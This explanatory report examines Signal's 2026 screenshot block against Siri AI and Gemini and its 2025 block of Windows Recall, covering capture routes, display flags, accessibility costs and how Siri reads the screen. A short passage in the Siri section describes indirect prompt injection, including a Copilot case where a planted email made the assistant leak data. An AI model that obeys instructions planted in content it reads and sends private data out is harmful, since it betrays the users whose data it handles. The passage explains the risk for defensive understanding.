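# Screen-reading AI agents in phone operating systems and Signal's screenshot block of November 2026

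## What is a screen-reading AI agent, and why does encryption not keep it out?

On 20 November 2026 the encrypted messenger Signal announced that it would keep the AI assistants in phone operating systems from capturing its users' chats. Signal now blocks screenshots inside its app on iOS 27, Apple's current iPhone system, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker (2026) called the way Apple and Google are building these assistants into their systems "an existential threat to Signal". A year earlier Signal had taken a similar step against Recall, the Windows 11 feature that regularly saves screenshots and makes them searchable.

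Signal is a free, open-source app for messages and calls, run by a nonprofit foundation. People choose it mostly for its end-to-end encryption, which only the devices of the people in a conversation can undo. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) calls an encrypted message ciphertext and anything unencrypted, even a photo or a video, plaintext. According to the paper, the core requirement is that the company providing the service cannot read what its users write to each other. Signal's servers carry the messages, but someone who broke into those servers would find only ciphertext.

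That promise covers a message only while it travels between devices. The recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and from then on its privacy depends on the phone and the person holding it. The recipient can forward the message, photograph it or read it aloud. Knodel and Fábrega note that even pasting a friend's messages into a chatbot does not strictly violate end-to-end encryption, though it may well violate the friend's confidence. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) points out that an assistant that reads the screen likewise has no encryption to break, because the text on the screen is already decrypted.

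### What the operating system does for an app

An app draws its window into a block of memory, and the operating system puts that window on the display. On Android, every window has such a drawing area, called a surface, and a system process named SurfaceFlinger combines all the visible surfaces into the one image that the user sees, according to Android's graphics documentation. Android's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager* explains that an app coming to the foreground has to request this memory from another system component. An open Signal chat therefore passes through system software before the user sees it. If the user lets Signal show message text in notifications, Signal also gives the decrypted text to the system, which displays it.

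The operating system also keeps apps out of each other's data. Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. In the example from Android's *Application Sandbox*, app A cannot read app B's data because it lacks the privileges. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces this separation. On iPhones, each app similarly gets a home directory at a randomly assigned location, and Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* states that a third-party app can reach information beyond its own only through services that the system explicitly provides. This separation, called sandboxing, is why a game or weather app on the same phone cannot simply open Signal's message database.

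But a sandbox separates apps from one another, and the operating system enforces that separation. An attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of Android's sandbox on a properly configured phone. An app has no comparable defence against the kernel, or against the process that assembles the app's window for display.

Google and Apple restrict much of their own system software, so not all of it can read everything. Android's sandbox covers the apps and libraries that belong to the operating system, and Apple's system apps hold signed permissions, called entitlements, for particular privileged jobs. An assistant may sit inside a sandbox like any other app and still receive the contents of a chat, because the maker of the operating system has built an interface that delivers them. In that sense, the company that makes the operating system decides whether an assistant can read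 Signal.

Operating systems have always had access to the pixels that apps display, and screen readers for blind people have long turned on-screen content into speech. Signal's May 2025 warning that AI agents could break "the blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems" therefore slightly overstates how separate the two were. Two things are new: a general-purpose model that can interpret whatever is on the screen, and a commercial reason to give it access.

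### Assistants that answer and assistants that act

An OS assistant is an AI assistant built into the operating system that can read app content and in some cases operate apps for the user. The two most relevant here are Siri AI, which Apple released on 14 September 2026, and Google's Gemini. Apple calls its screen-reading feature "Onscreen Awareness", and Google calls its version "Intelligent Screen Context" (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Google's settings menu shortens the name to "Screen context".

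At its simplest, such an assistant answers questions. In the press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) gives the example of a user who receives a text about a potluck and asks Siri what to bring. The user then has Siri add a recipe to the Notes app. At that point the assistant becomes an agent, because it carries out a task in an app for the user. The new version of Apple's Passwords app, announced the same day, can navigate websites, sign in and replace weak passwords (Apple, 2026). Gemini can already order food and book rides in other companies' Android apps, according to *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026).

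An agent tends to read more when it acts than when it answers a question. Answering a question about a potluck takes one look at one message. But an agent that operates an app through its visible buttons has to read the screen again after each tap to see what the tap did, and it also reads anything else displayed there.

It also matters who decides when the assistant reads the screen. When a user opens Gemini over an app, Google offers a button labelled "Ask about…", and a user who taps it has asked for the screen to be read. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* explains that, with Intelligent Screen Context turned on, Gemini can infer for itself when the visible screen would help with a conversation. Google's example is the question "what's the image on my screen?", which is close to an explicit request. A question that doesn't mention the screen is more awkward,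 because the user may not realise that Gemini has treated the screen as relevant and read it. Recall takes screenshots on its own schedule, without any question from the user.

Capturing a chat is also different from storing it. An assistant captures a chat when it copies the content out of the app to somewhere it can use it, and that copy might exist for a second or two in the phone's memory. The chat is stored if a copy is kept after the answer is finished. A stored copy is more serious for Signal's users because it can outlast the original. When Signal deletes a disappearing message on schedule, any copy in someone else's database is unaffected. Whittaker's post puts capture and storage together, describing user data as "captured, stored, and made accessible" to the assistant's local database or remote server, but evidence that an assistant captures a screen doesn't show that anyone keeps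 the copy.

### The capture routes

A capture route is a way for app content to reach an assistant. The most familiar route is the screen image, or screenshot. A vision model, which takes pictures as input, can interpret the image directly, or text-recognition software can first convert it to text. Either way, the assistant gets what a person would have seen on the screen, including names, photos and any part of the previous message still visible at the top.

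The system can also give an assistant screen text, which is the words and layout of a window as structured data, so the assistant doesn't have to interpret an image. Android has done this since version 6.0, according to its developer guide. When the user summons the assistant by holding the Home button or speaking a phrase, Android passes it the text and layout of the screen along with a screenshot. This happens even if the app's developer has written no code for it, unless the app has marked the window as secure. Developers can supply more information through Android's *AssistContent*, a container for content "to hand to an assistant at the user's request". Much of the screen text comes from the labels that developers write for blind users' screen readers, so an app that is easy to use without sight is also easy for an assistant to read. A developer can't remove the labels to block the assistant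 without also shutting out the people who need them.

Some routes work when the app is not on the screen. Siri AI can find things in third-party apps, but only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, the search index on Apple's phones. This route can reach old messages as easily as new ones. Notifications are another source. In a guide that predates Siri AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that Google's Utilities feature could read, summarise and answer notifications, including Signal's, once the user had granted access. Apple's software could also summarise notifications, using models that run on the phone.

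Whittaker warns that agents could also retrieve "content already present on a user's device via the filesystem", though she cites no reported case. For example, a photo saved from a chat to the phone's gallery has already left Signal's sandbox.

The last route, accessibility access, is the broadest. An accessibility service is software meant for people with disabilities, with deep permission to read and operate other apps. An AI agent that obtains this permission can see the text in other apps and press their buttons. The agent doesn't have to come from the maker of the operating system. Whittaker's example is Meta's agent Muse, which can end up with much the same view of the screen as an OS assistant. She objects that such products encourage users to grant deep permissions during setup.

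### One message from keyboard to answer

Suppose Ana sends Ben a message on Signal: "The clinic moved me to Thursday at three." Ben opens the chat and, with the message on his screen, asks his phone's assistant whether he is free to drive her.

| What happens | Is the text readable there? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana types the message | Yes | Ana, her keyboard software and her phone's operating system |
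| Signal encrypts it on Ana's phone | Yes before, no after | Signal's code |
| It travels through Signal's servers | No | Signal and the network operators |
| Signal decrypts it on Ben's phone | Yes, inside Signal's sandbox | Signal's code |
| A notification appears | Yes, if Ben allows message text in notifications | Ben's settings and the operating system |
| Ben opens the chat and the system displays it | Yes | The operating system |
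| Ben asks his question and the system passes the screen to the assistant | Yes | The maker of the operating system, subject to Ben's settings and any block in Signal |
| A model works out the answer | Yes, to the phone or server that runs the model | The maker of the operating system |
| The answer appears | Yes | Ben and the maker of the operating system |

End-to-end encryption protects the message from the moment Signal encrypts it on Ana's phone until Signal decrypts it on Ben's. Assistants can be active both before encryption and after decryption. Siri AI, for example, proofreads text as people type it, and Apple says this works within most third-party apps, so on some phones an AI feature may handle a message before Signal encrypts it.

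If the model runs entirely on Ben's phone, Ana's message goes no further than the device she sent it to. Larger models need a server, so the phone has to send the message on. That connection is encrypted too, but the server is one of its two ends and has to decrypt the text to use it. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues describe one way around this in principle, fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on data that stays encrypted. For example, it can add two encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted sum without decrypting either one. A model that ran this way could answer Ben without anyone at the company running the server being able to read Ana's message, but they judged the method far too slow for today's large models.

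Companies can instead process data in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server designed so that even its operator cannot see the data. Apple sends Siri AI's heavier requests to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, and states that users' personal data there is neither stored nor accessible to Apple or anyone else. De Alfaro and colleagues regard such hardware as a large improvement on ordinary servers but do not accept it as a substitute for end-to-end encryption. Encryption is secure if the mathematics and software are sound, but a trusted execution environment also needs well-designed and well-made hardware, and researchers keep finding flaws in that hardware.

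The assistant's answer can also become a copy of the message. If the assistant tells Ben that he is free to drive Ana to the clinic on Thursday at three, it has repeated most of what she wrote. The new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices through iCloud.

Ana has agreed to none of this and may not know that Ben's phone has an assistant. Encryption never protected her from Ben himself, who could have told his sister about the clinic. Whether the assistant adds a new risk depends on whether it is just a tool in Ben's hands. Knodel and Fábrega treat this as a question of what counts as an "end" in end-to-end encryption, and their recommendations suggest where to draw the line. Messages should be processed on the user's own device whenever possible. Otherwise, no third party should be able to see or use them, and they should serve only that user's requests.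 A model on Ben's phone that answers Ben and keeps nothing is hard to distinguish from Ben reading his own messages. If a company's server can read the text or keeps it for some later purpose, Ana's message is exposed to a company that she never chose and that Ben may not have noticed.

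## How did Signal come to block Microsoft Recall on Windows?

Signal let people hide their chats on phones before it had to worry about AI assistants. It named the option Screen security on Android and Hide Screen in App Switcher on iPhones. The app switcher shows a small picture of each recently used app, and the picture of Signal can show part of a chat to anyone holding the phone or looking over the owner's shoulder. With the option on, a blue screen with the Signal logo covers the chat, according to Signal's help page. Users can turn it on or off in the app's privacy settings.

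According to the help page, which doesn't distinguish between Android phones and iPhones, the option also prevents screenshots. But the iPhone option's name mentions only the app switcher, and Signal added a separate screenshot block for iOS 27 in November 2026, which suggests that the older iPhone option did less than the Android one. On both systems, the option covers only the phone where the user turns it on. Ana can use it to hide her chat with Ben from someone who picks up her phone, but Ben can still take a screenshot of the chat on his.

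An option like this helps against a nosy relative or a thief. In May 2024 Microsoft announced an operating system that takes screenshots on its own schedule, which Signal had not had to deal with before.

### How Recall works

Recall is meant to help people find something they remember seeing on their computer when they can't remember where. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compares it to a photographic memory of apps, websites, images and documents. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a processor built for AI work.

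A background process repeatedly saves a picture of the screen, which Microsoft calls a snapshot. Microsoft says only that this happens "periodically", while Signal says it happens every few seconds. According to Microsoft's guide for developers, Windows then divides the picture into regions and uses image recognition to identify what they show. Text recognition makes any writing in the picture searchable.

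Recall then indexes the pictures and text as vectors, lists of numbers that place items with similar meanings close together, so a search for "doctor's appointment" may find a message that mentions only a clinic. The user can type a description or scroll back along a timeline. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) lists what Windows stores with each snapshot, including the time, the text in the window's title bar and how long the user spent in the app.

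None of this needs an internet connection. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that the snapshots stay on the computer, that Microsoft can't view them, and that it doesn't share them with other companies or other users of the same PC. Recall therefore follows Knodel and Fábrega's advice to process messages on the user's device, but it is useful only because it keeps the snapshots.

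### Withdrawal and redesign

Microsoft intended to launch Recall as a preview on 18 June 2024, alongside the first Copilot+ PCs. Before then, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that an attacker could extract information from Recall's unencrypted database of screenshots, and he released a tool, TotalRecall, to demonstrate it, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* lists shared computers and malware among Recall's dangers.

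On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to sign in with Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or a fingerprint, before viewing their snapshots. Microsoft encrypted the search index as well. Six days later it called off the public launch and moved Recall to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. Signal later wrote that Microsoft "quickly pulled the feature", which is a fair description, although Recall had not yet reached the public.

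In September 2024 Microsoft described a more thorough redesign. Windows now encrypts each snapshot with a separate key and protects the keys inside an enclave, a region of memory sealed off from everything else, including administrators and the Windows kernel, by the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows. Searches run inside the enclave, and only the results leave it. The user's permission expires after a time, which makes it harder for malware to wait for the user to sign in and then read the snapshots. A filter, on by default, tries to keep passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers out of the snapshots. Users can also remove Recall from Windows.

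Microsoft began testing this version with Insiders on 22 November 2024 and released it for Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025. The changes made the stored snapshots much harder to break into but did little to limit what Recall captured. If Ben turned Recall on and didn't filter out Signal, it saved his chats along with everything else on his screen.

### The block of May 2025

Signal responded less than four weeks after the release, on 21 May 2025, in a post titled *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. It added a Screen security setting to Signal Desktop and turned it on for everyone with Windows 11. SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart 'Windows Recall'* reports that screenshots of the chat window come out blank, whether the user or Recall takes them.

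Users can turn the setting off, but Signal made it hard to accidentally disable. The app warns that Windows may capture screenshots of Signal and use them "for features that may not be private", then asks for confirmation.

The setting uses a Windows function named SetWindowDisplayAffinity, which lets an app set a flag that controls where the contents of its window may appear. A Windows component called the Desktop Window Manager combines all the open windows into one image, much as SurfaceFlinger does on Android, and also supplies the image for screenshot tools. When an app has set the flag, the Desktop Window Manager still sends the window to the monitor but leaves it out of the screenshot tool's image, as the security company IOActive explains in *The DRM flag that isn't DRM*. Recall captures the screen the same way, so the flag works against it too, and Signal doesn't have to detect whether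 the computer has Recall.

The function accepts three values, which Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* defines as follows:

| Value | On the monitor | In a capture |
|---|---|---|
| WDA_NONE | The window appears normally | The window appears normally |
| WDA_MONITOR | The window appears normally | The window appears with no content |
| WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE | The window appears normally | The window does not appear at all |

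The function dates from Windows 7, but Microsoft did not add the value that removes a window completely until a 2020 version of Windows 10. According to Microsoft's *New ways to do screen capture* (2019), it was added because some apps needed to keep things like their recording buttons out of a captured image without leaving a black patch.

It isn't quite clear whether Signal's window disappears from screenshots or shows up as a black rectangle. Signal Desktop uses Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology, and turns the protection on with an Electron command. An Electron code change, *feat: support exclude from capture on Windows*, made that command remove the window completely on newer versions of Windows. That fits Signal's statement that "nothing will appear". But SecurityWeek describes a blank frame, and the picture at the top of Signal's post shows a black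 rectangle on a Windows desktop. The messages are hidden in both cases, but a black rectangle also reveals that a protected window was open and how large it was.

Signal calls the flag digital rights management (DRM), the term for techniques that film and streaming companies use to prevent copying. The label fits what users see, because a screenshot of a film on Windows also tends to come out blank, but the two techniques work differently. The strongest streaming DRM decrypts the video inside protected hardware, so the operating system never has a viewable picture. Windows does have a viewable picture of Signal's window, but leaves it out of certain copies of the screen.

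Microsoft is partly responsible for the confusion. On the function's reference page, it warns that the function, unlike DRM or a security feature, can't guarantee protection, for example against someone who photographs the screen. But Signal took its description from other Microsoft documentation, which promises that the window's content won't show up in Recall "or any other screenshot application". Invantive's *Disable Microsoft Recall by default* quotes more of that passage, in which Microsoft advises makers of remote desktop software and does call the setting a "DRM flag".

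The weaker technique was probably enough for Signal's purpose. IOActive criticises companies that sell the flag as protection for sensitive data, but it considers Signal's decision defensible because Recall is an operating system feature that captures the screen in the normal way. The flag won't reliably stop malicious software already running under the user's account, and Signal never said it would.

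### What happens to a disappearing message

Disappearing messages show most clearly why Signal cared about Recall's store of screenshots, even though it never leaves the user's computer. Suppose Ana has set her chat with Ben so that messages vanish five minutes after he reads them. Ben has turned on Recall and turned off Signal's Screen security. He opens the chat on his PC and reads "The clinic moved me to Thursday at three."

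While the message is on Ben's screen, Recall takes a snapshot. Windows recognises the words, adds them to the index and encrypts the picture. Five minutes later Signal deletes the message, but the snapshot remains. Ben can choose how long Recall keeps snapshots and how much disk space they may fill. When they reach that limit, Windows deletes the oldest first. Until Windows deletes this one, he can search Recall for "clinic" and see Ana's message as it looked on the day she sent it. Recall's filter for sensitive information is unlikely to help, since a medical appointment isn't a password, ID number or card number.

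Disappearing messages work best between two people who both want the conversation gone. Even then, Recall can save a copy of the messages without Ben deciding to keep anything. Windows shows an icon near the clock while it is saving snapshots, but people easily stop noticing an icon that is always there. Ana can't see Ben's screen, so she gets no notice.

With Screen security on, Recall's snapshot still shows the rest of Ben's desktop, but not Ana's message. The setting affects only new captures, so older snapshots of the chat remain until Ben deletes them or Windows runs out of room. It also flags only Signal's own window, so it wouldn't hide message text that Ben lets Windows display in notifications. Most importantly, Ben controls the setting on his computer, and Ana's own Screen security has no effect there.

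### What the block costs

The flag blocks Recall and every other program that copies the screen. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* describes the block as applying to both Recall and users. A person who wants to save an abusive message as evidence has to find the setting and confirm the warning first. IOActive adds that a flagged window also disappears from screen sharing in video calls, so a user can't easily show Signal to a colleague who is helping with a problem.

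The more serious drawback affects people with disabilities. Signal acknowledges that screen readers and magnification tools may not work correctly with the setting on, but doesn't say which products fail or how often. Magnifiers are the more obvious concern, because a tool that enlarges a copy of the screen can't show Signal's window if Windows leaves it out of the copy. Many screen readers depend mainly on the labels and text that an app supplies, which the flag doesn't remove, though some can also read text from an image when an app has poor labels. Signal responded by making the setting easy to find and arguing that people who care about privacy shouldn't have to give up accessibility for the sake of AI features.

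Signal defended the trade-off by saying that Microsoft "has simply given us no other option". This justifies blocking screenshots as a method better than it justifies turning the block on by default. Microsoft had given app developers no setting that kept a window out of Recall but still allowed other screenshots, so Signal could keep its chats out by itself only by blocking every ordinary capture.

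Signal could instead have left the setting off and explained it to the people who needed it. Its post doesn't mention that Recall is off until a user turns it on, or that Recall needs a Copilot+ PC. On many Windows 11 computers, the default therefore blocks screenshots even though Recall isn't available. Ben can also exclude Signal in Recall's own settings. Signal's help page recommends doing this, or turning Recall off, before disabling Screen security. For someone who uses a magnifier, disabling Screen security and excluding Signal from Recall is clearly better, because the magnifier works again and Recall still captures nothing from Signal.

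The best argument for the default is that these alternatives all rely on Ben to protect Ana's message. He chose Recall, and he would have to remember the filter. If most people never change a setting, leaving protection off by default in effect leaves the people who write to Signal's users unprotected. Signal also made it simple for Ben to turn the protection off. On balance the default seems reasonable for a messenger that people choose for its privacy, though a blind user who found Signal harder to use as a result might well disagree.

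### Microsoft's response and other apps

Microsoft doesn't seem to have replied to Signal directly. The closest thing to a response is in its developer guide, where Microsoft recommends the same function for any app that needs to keep its content out of Recall. Microsoft evidently regards Signal's method as legitimate. The recommendation also confirms Signal's complaint, because an app that follows it blocks its users' own screenshots.

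Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations could write rules to keep certain content, such as documents with a restricted sensitivity label, out of Recall snapshots. The feature began rolling out in April 2026 and is off by default. Only an organisation's administrators can write the rules, so the feature does not help Signal, or Ben on his own laptop.

Web browsers have a better option than Signal had, because Recall doesn't save private browsing windows in Edge, Firefox, Chrome, Opera and other browsers based on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Signal argued in its post that private messages deserve at least as much caution. In July 2025 the browser Brave began marking all of its windows as private, so that Recall ignores them but users can still take screenshots. The ad blocker AdGuard added an option to its Windows program that disables Recall for the whole computer. Brave's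 approach inconveniences its users the least, but it relies on an exception that Microsoft made for browsers.

By early February 2026, Windows Central's *You won* was reporting, from people familiar with Microsoft's plans, that the company thought the current version of Recall had failed and was considering how to rework it, possibly under another name. In March, Hagenah told Microsoft that he could extract Recall's contents again. His tool needed no special privileges and collected the snapshots after the user had signed in and the enclave had released them for display. It did not break the new encryption or the enclave, both of which he praised. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying this was within Recall's documented design.

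Microsoft is right that malware running under a user's account can do a great deal of damage even without Recall. But if a Signal message was ever on an unprotected screen, Recall may let such malware recover it weeks after it disappeared, which the malware couldn't otherwise do.

In July 2026 Microsoft's guide for users still labelled Recall a preview, more than a year after its release. In October TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* described an alternative called Context Vault that Microsoft was testing. People would have to install the app from the Microsoft Store, and it takes no automatic screenshots, so they would have to add material themselves. That would remove most of Signal's objection, since Ben would have to decide to save Ana's message. But Microsoft has not said that Context Vault will replace Recall, and as of August 2026 Signal still blocked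 screenshots on Windows 11 by default.

### The warning about agents

In a May 2025 post, Signal treated Recall as a crude early case and predicted "more sophisticated threats" from AI agents with broad permissions, weak security and heavy demand for data. It wanted developers to be able to keep such systems out of their apps. Signal also rejected the idea that a model is safe because it runs on the user's own computer, pointing out that a local model with the right permissions could scan someone's documents and build a detailed profile for advertising in other apps.

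Signal's prediction was about both what agents would do and who would control them. If Recall malfunctions, the likely harm is that someone sees an old screen. An agent that can read files, open apps and send messages has more ways to move private text. Signal cited no incident in which an agent had done this to its users, so its 2025 prediction was a forecast based on how such products work. Signal also made a more concrete threat, writing that it would have to stop supporting an operating system that was no longer a suitable foundation for private messaging.

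Signal's leaders kept up the campaign after the Windows block. Whittaker made the case against agents in *The Economist* in September 2025. That December, she and Udbhav Tiwari, who runs Signal's policy work, gave a talk titled "AI Agent, AI Spy" at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany, with Recall as one of their main examples. They argued that an operating system with a built-in agent is no longer a fairly neutral manager of the computer's resources, because it starts to serve goals set by its maker. Most people didn't have Recall, and those who did had to switch it on. The risk Signal described would affect far more people once Apple and Google built screen-reading assistants into their phones.

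## How does Siri AI read an iPhone's screen?

Siri AI came to iPhones with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, after two years of delays. In 2024, Apple had promised an assistant that understands the screen. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* reported in November 2024 that developers could already make their apps' onscreen content available to Siri, although the assistant that would use it was far from ready.

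Apple developed the models behind Siri AI with technology from Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' guide *Siri AI in iOS 27*, so the two assistants in this dispute are related. Users can turn Siri AI off and go back to the older assistant, now named Siri Classic.

### Asking about the screen, the past or a picture

Onscreen Awareness lets a user ask about whatever is on the display without describing it. MacRumors' guide, written during the beta test, gives sample requests such as "Summarize this", "Translate this menu" and "Can you give me directions here?" Siri needs the screen's contents to work out what "this" or "here" refers to. According to the guide, Siri can analyse images on the screen as well as read text.

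Apple uses the term "personal context" for what Siri can find elsewhere on the phone. A user can ask "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" with the Messages app closed, and Siri searches for the answer. Siri can also search emails, photos and files.

Visual Intelligence starts with a picture. In the iPhone's Camera app, a user taps the shutter button to ask Siri about what is in front of the phone. On an iPad, the feature is part of taking a screenshot, and on a Mac, a keyboard shortcut lets the user select something on the display. Apple's developer documentation calls what Visual Intelligence captures a scene, such as a screenshot or a photo. People who use it on a chat therefore know that they are taking a picture of the conversation. Onscreen Awareness doesn't require the user to take a picture, and someone who asks a question out loud may not think of that as copying the screen.

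| Feature | What the user does | What Siri draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Onscreen Awareness | Asks about something on the display | What the screen shows, plus any details the app supplies |
| Personal context | Asks about something from earlier | The phone's search index |
| Visual Intelligence | Takes a photo or screenshot, or selects part of the display | That picture |
| App actions | Asks Siri to do something | Tools that apps offer to Siri |

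An iPhone user can call up Siri AI by saying "Siri" or "Hey Siri", pressing the side button, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black area at the top of newer iPhones' screens. Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search feature. Klosowski (2026) points out in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that someone who pulls down on the screen just to look for an app or a contact now also invokes Siri.

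### The system orchestrator

A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects these features. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes it as a layer that coordinates data flowing among the semantic index, onscreen information and the tools that carry out actions inside apps.

The semantic index is the part of Spotlight that finds things by meaning as well as by exact words, as Recall's index does. The tools are actions that developers have prepared for Siri, such as sending a message or creating a calendar event. Apple calls the collection the App Toolbox. According to MacRumors' guide, the App Toolbox identifies which tools might help with a request.

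At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple showed Siri handling several tasks in one conversation. A presenter asked for the football World Cup schedule and then for help planning a party around one match. Siri took the schedule from the web and suggested dishes from the two competing countries. It also found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, then drafted an invitation for a group chat, all without the presenter opening an app.

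According to Apple, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". That statement doesn't cover the model that interprets the request, which may run on a server.

### Following one request

Apple has described what the parts do, but not the exact order in which they work or everything they pass to one another, so the steps below are partly a reconstruction. Suppose Ana writes to Ben in Apple's Messages app, "We've moved to 14 Mill Lane." With her message on the screen, Ben presses the side button and says, "Add this address to her contact card."

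1. Siri converts Ben's speech to text and gives it to a model, which has to work out what "this address" and "her" refer to.
2. The screen supplies both answers. It shows the address in the message and Ana's name at the top of the conversation.
3. Siri looks for Ana's contact card. If Ben knows two people named Ana, Siri can ask him which one he means.
4. The App Toolbox identifies a tool that edits contact cards. The tool has blanks for the person and the new details, and the model fills them in.
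5. Siri may ask Ben to confirm the change. It then runs the tool and tells him the result.

The Contacts app has to receive the address in a form it can use. Apple's developer guide, *Providing contextual cues to Apple Intelligence and Siri*, illustrates this with the Maps app, which can't give directions to a picture of a landmark. Apple has therefore defined standard formats for people, names and places, which one app can fill in and another can read.

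Siri may act without asking Ben to confirm. In a talk for developers at the same conference, Apple engineer Antonio Cancio said that Siri can ask for confirmation before an action with meaningful side effects, especially if it changes something the user has shared with others. But by default, Siri treats an app's content as private to the user and may not ask. Siri might therefore check with Ben before changing a lunch that five colleagues have in their calendars, but not before changing a contact card that only he sees.

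Confirmation also offers some protection against indirect prompt injection. A model receives the text it reads in the same stream as the user's instructions, so it may treat a sentence in a message as a command. The programmer Simon Willison, cited in Scientific American, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of reading private data, taking in text from strangers and being able to send information out. Siri AI can do all three. The article also describes a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could plant instructions and leak data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. The article was published before Siri AI's release and reports no such attack on it.

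### Pixels and annotations

Cancio's talk also gives the clearest account of how Siri gets the contents of the screen. When someone starts a request, he explains, Siri understands the text on the screen, but its understanding is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels", the coloured dots that make up the displayed image. Siri can therefore read the visible text in any app without the developer doing anything.

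His example is a sample music app named CosmoTunes. Without help from the developer, Siri can read the track titles on the screen but can't play the tracks. It may also be unable to name the artist if the name isn't on the screen.

Developers can fill these gaps with annotations. An app keeps a record, which Apple calls an entity, of each thing it handles, such as a song or a message. The developer attaches the entity's identifier to the part of the screen that shows it. Siri can then identify which entities are visible and where they are, so it can interpret a request like "play the third one". To save time, Siri can request a short text description of each entity before the full record.

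Siri AI therefore reads the image of every app and also gets structured data from apps whose developers supply it. The structured data can include items that are not visible on the screen. One kind of annotation, intended for long lists, lets Siri find an item that the user selected and then scrolled out of sight. Apple's guide for developers includes a picture of a chat in which every message has its own entity. A messenger built that way would give Siri much more information than the words on the display.

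According to the guide, what people view in an app also "remains private to your app unless you tell the system about it". A developer reading only this might conclude that Siri can't read an app without annotations, which Cancio's talk contradicts. Both statements can be true if the quoted sentence refers to the records behind the interface. Siri doesn't receive Ana's message as a record with a sender and a time, but it can still read the words. The annotations date from iOS 18.2, long before Siri AI's release, which may explain the guide's wording. The distinction is little comfort to Signal's users, because the words are usually the sensitive part of a message.

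Suppose Ana sends her new address on Signal, and Signal has supplied no annotations and has not blocked Siri. By Apple's account, Ben's request could still succeed. Siri can read "14 Mill Lane" and Ana's name from the pixels, and only the app that receives the text has to offer Siri tools, which Contacts does. Without support from Signal, Siri could not use such tools to reply to Ana in Signal, or look up an earlier message that Ben had scrolled past. Signal can prevent both by not building support for them, but it has to actively block Siri to protect the words on the screen.

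Apple doesn't say in its talk or guide whether the model receives a picture of the screen or only words that text-recognition software has extracted from it. It also doesn't say whether Siri reads the whole display or just the relevant part, or how long the phone keeps the image. Cancio mentions only text, but MacRumors' sample requests include asking Siri to explain a chart, which suggests that Siri can interpret at least some pictures too. Either way, some part of the system has to copy the displayed image before Siri can read its pixels. In that sense Siri AI takes a screenshot, even if it never saves one to the user's photo library. Signal's block on iOS 27 relies on the same reasoning.

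*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites the EFF's September finding that neither users nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness for a particular app at launch. Six weeks later, Apple gave users that choice with the Excluded Apps setting.

### Does Siri read the screen without a request?

Apple describes Onscreen Awareness as a response to the user. In 2024 it wrote in its documentation that Siri could retrieve onscreen content when someone asked about it or wanted to act on it. Cancio also says that Siri understands the text when people "start a Siri request". Neither source describes a background process like Recall's, so Siri AI is much less intrusive in this respect.

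The older description covers questions about the screen, but Cancio's would also fit requests unrelated to it. If Ben has a Signal chat open and asks for tomorrow's weather, Siri doesn't need to read the chat. Apple doesn't say in the talk whether Siri reads it anyway or first decides whether the screen is relevant. The merger of Siri and Spotlight raises a similar question, because a person may swipe down just to find the calculator. Apple may well have designed Siri to ignore the screen in both cases, but it hasn't published enough detail to confirm it.

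Other features of the new system, such as automatic proofreading, work without a request. iOS 27.2 also added Suggested Actions to Apple's Messages app (Pandey, 2026, *Everything new in iOS 27.2*), and the name implies that the phone looks for things to suggest before anyone asks. Neither feature is evidence that Siri reads a whole Signal chat unprompted. The claim that Siri reads only when asked is accurate for Onscreen Awareness but too broad for Apple's AI features as a whole.

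### What the search index holds

Unlike Onscreen Awareness, the semantic index has to be built by the phone in advance so that Siri can search it quickly when a request comes. Apple started preparing before iOS 27 came out. According to Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates*, version 26.6 optimised the Spotlight index for iOS 27.

Apple's own apps, such as Mail and Messages, contribute to the index. Third-party apps do so only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, found that Siri AI used information from such apps in the third test version of iOS 27, in July.

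To add content, a developer marks a type of entity as suitable for the index and submits the individual items. In CosmoTunes, Cancio submits every playlist but none of the songs. This lets him ask Siri for a playlist by name. For some kinds of app, Siri can also search by meaning. The developer has to add new items to the index, update old ones and delete entries when people remove the content.

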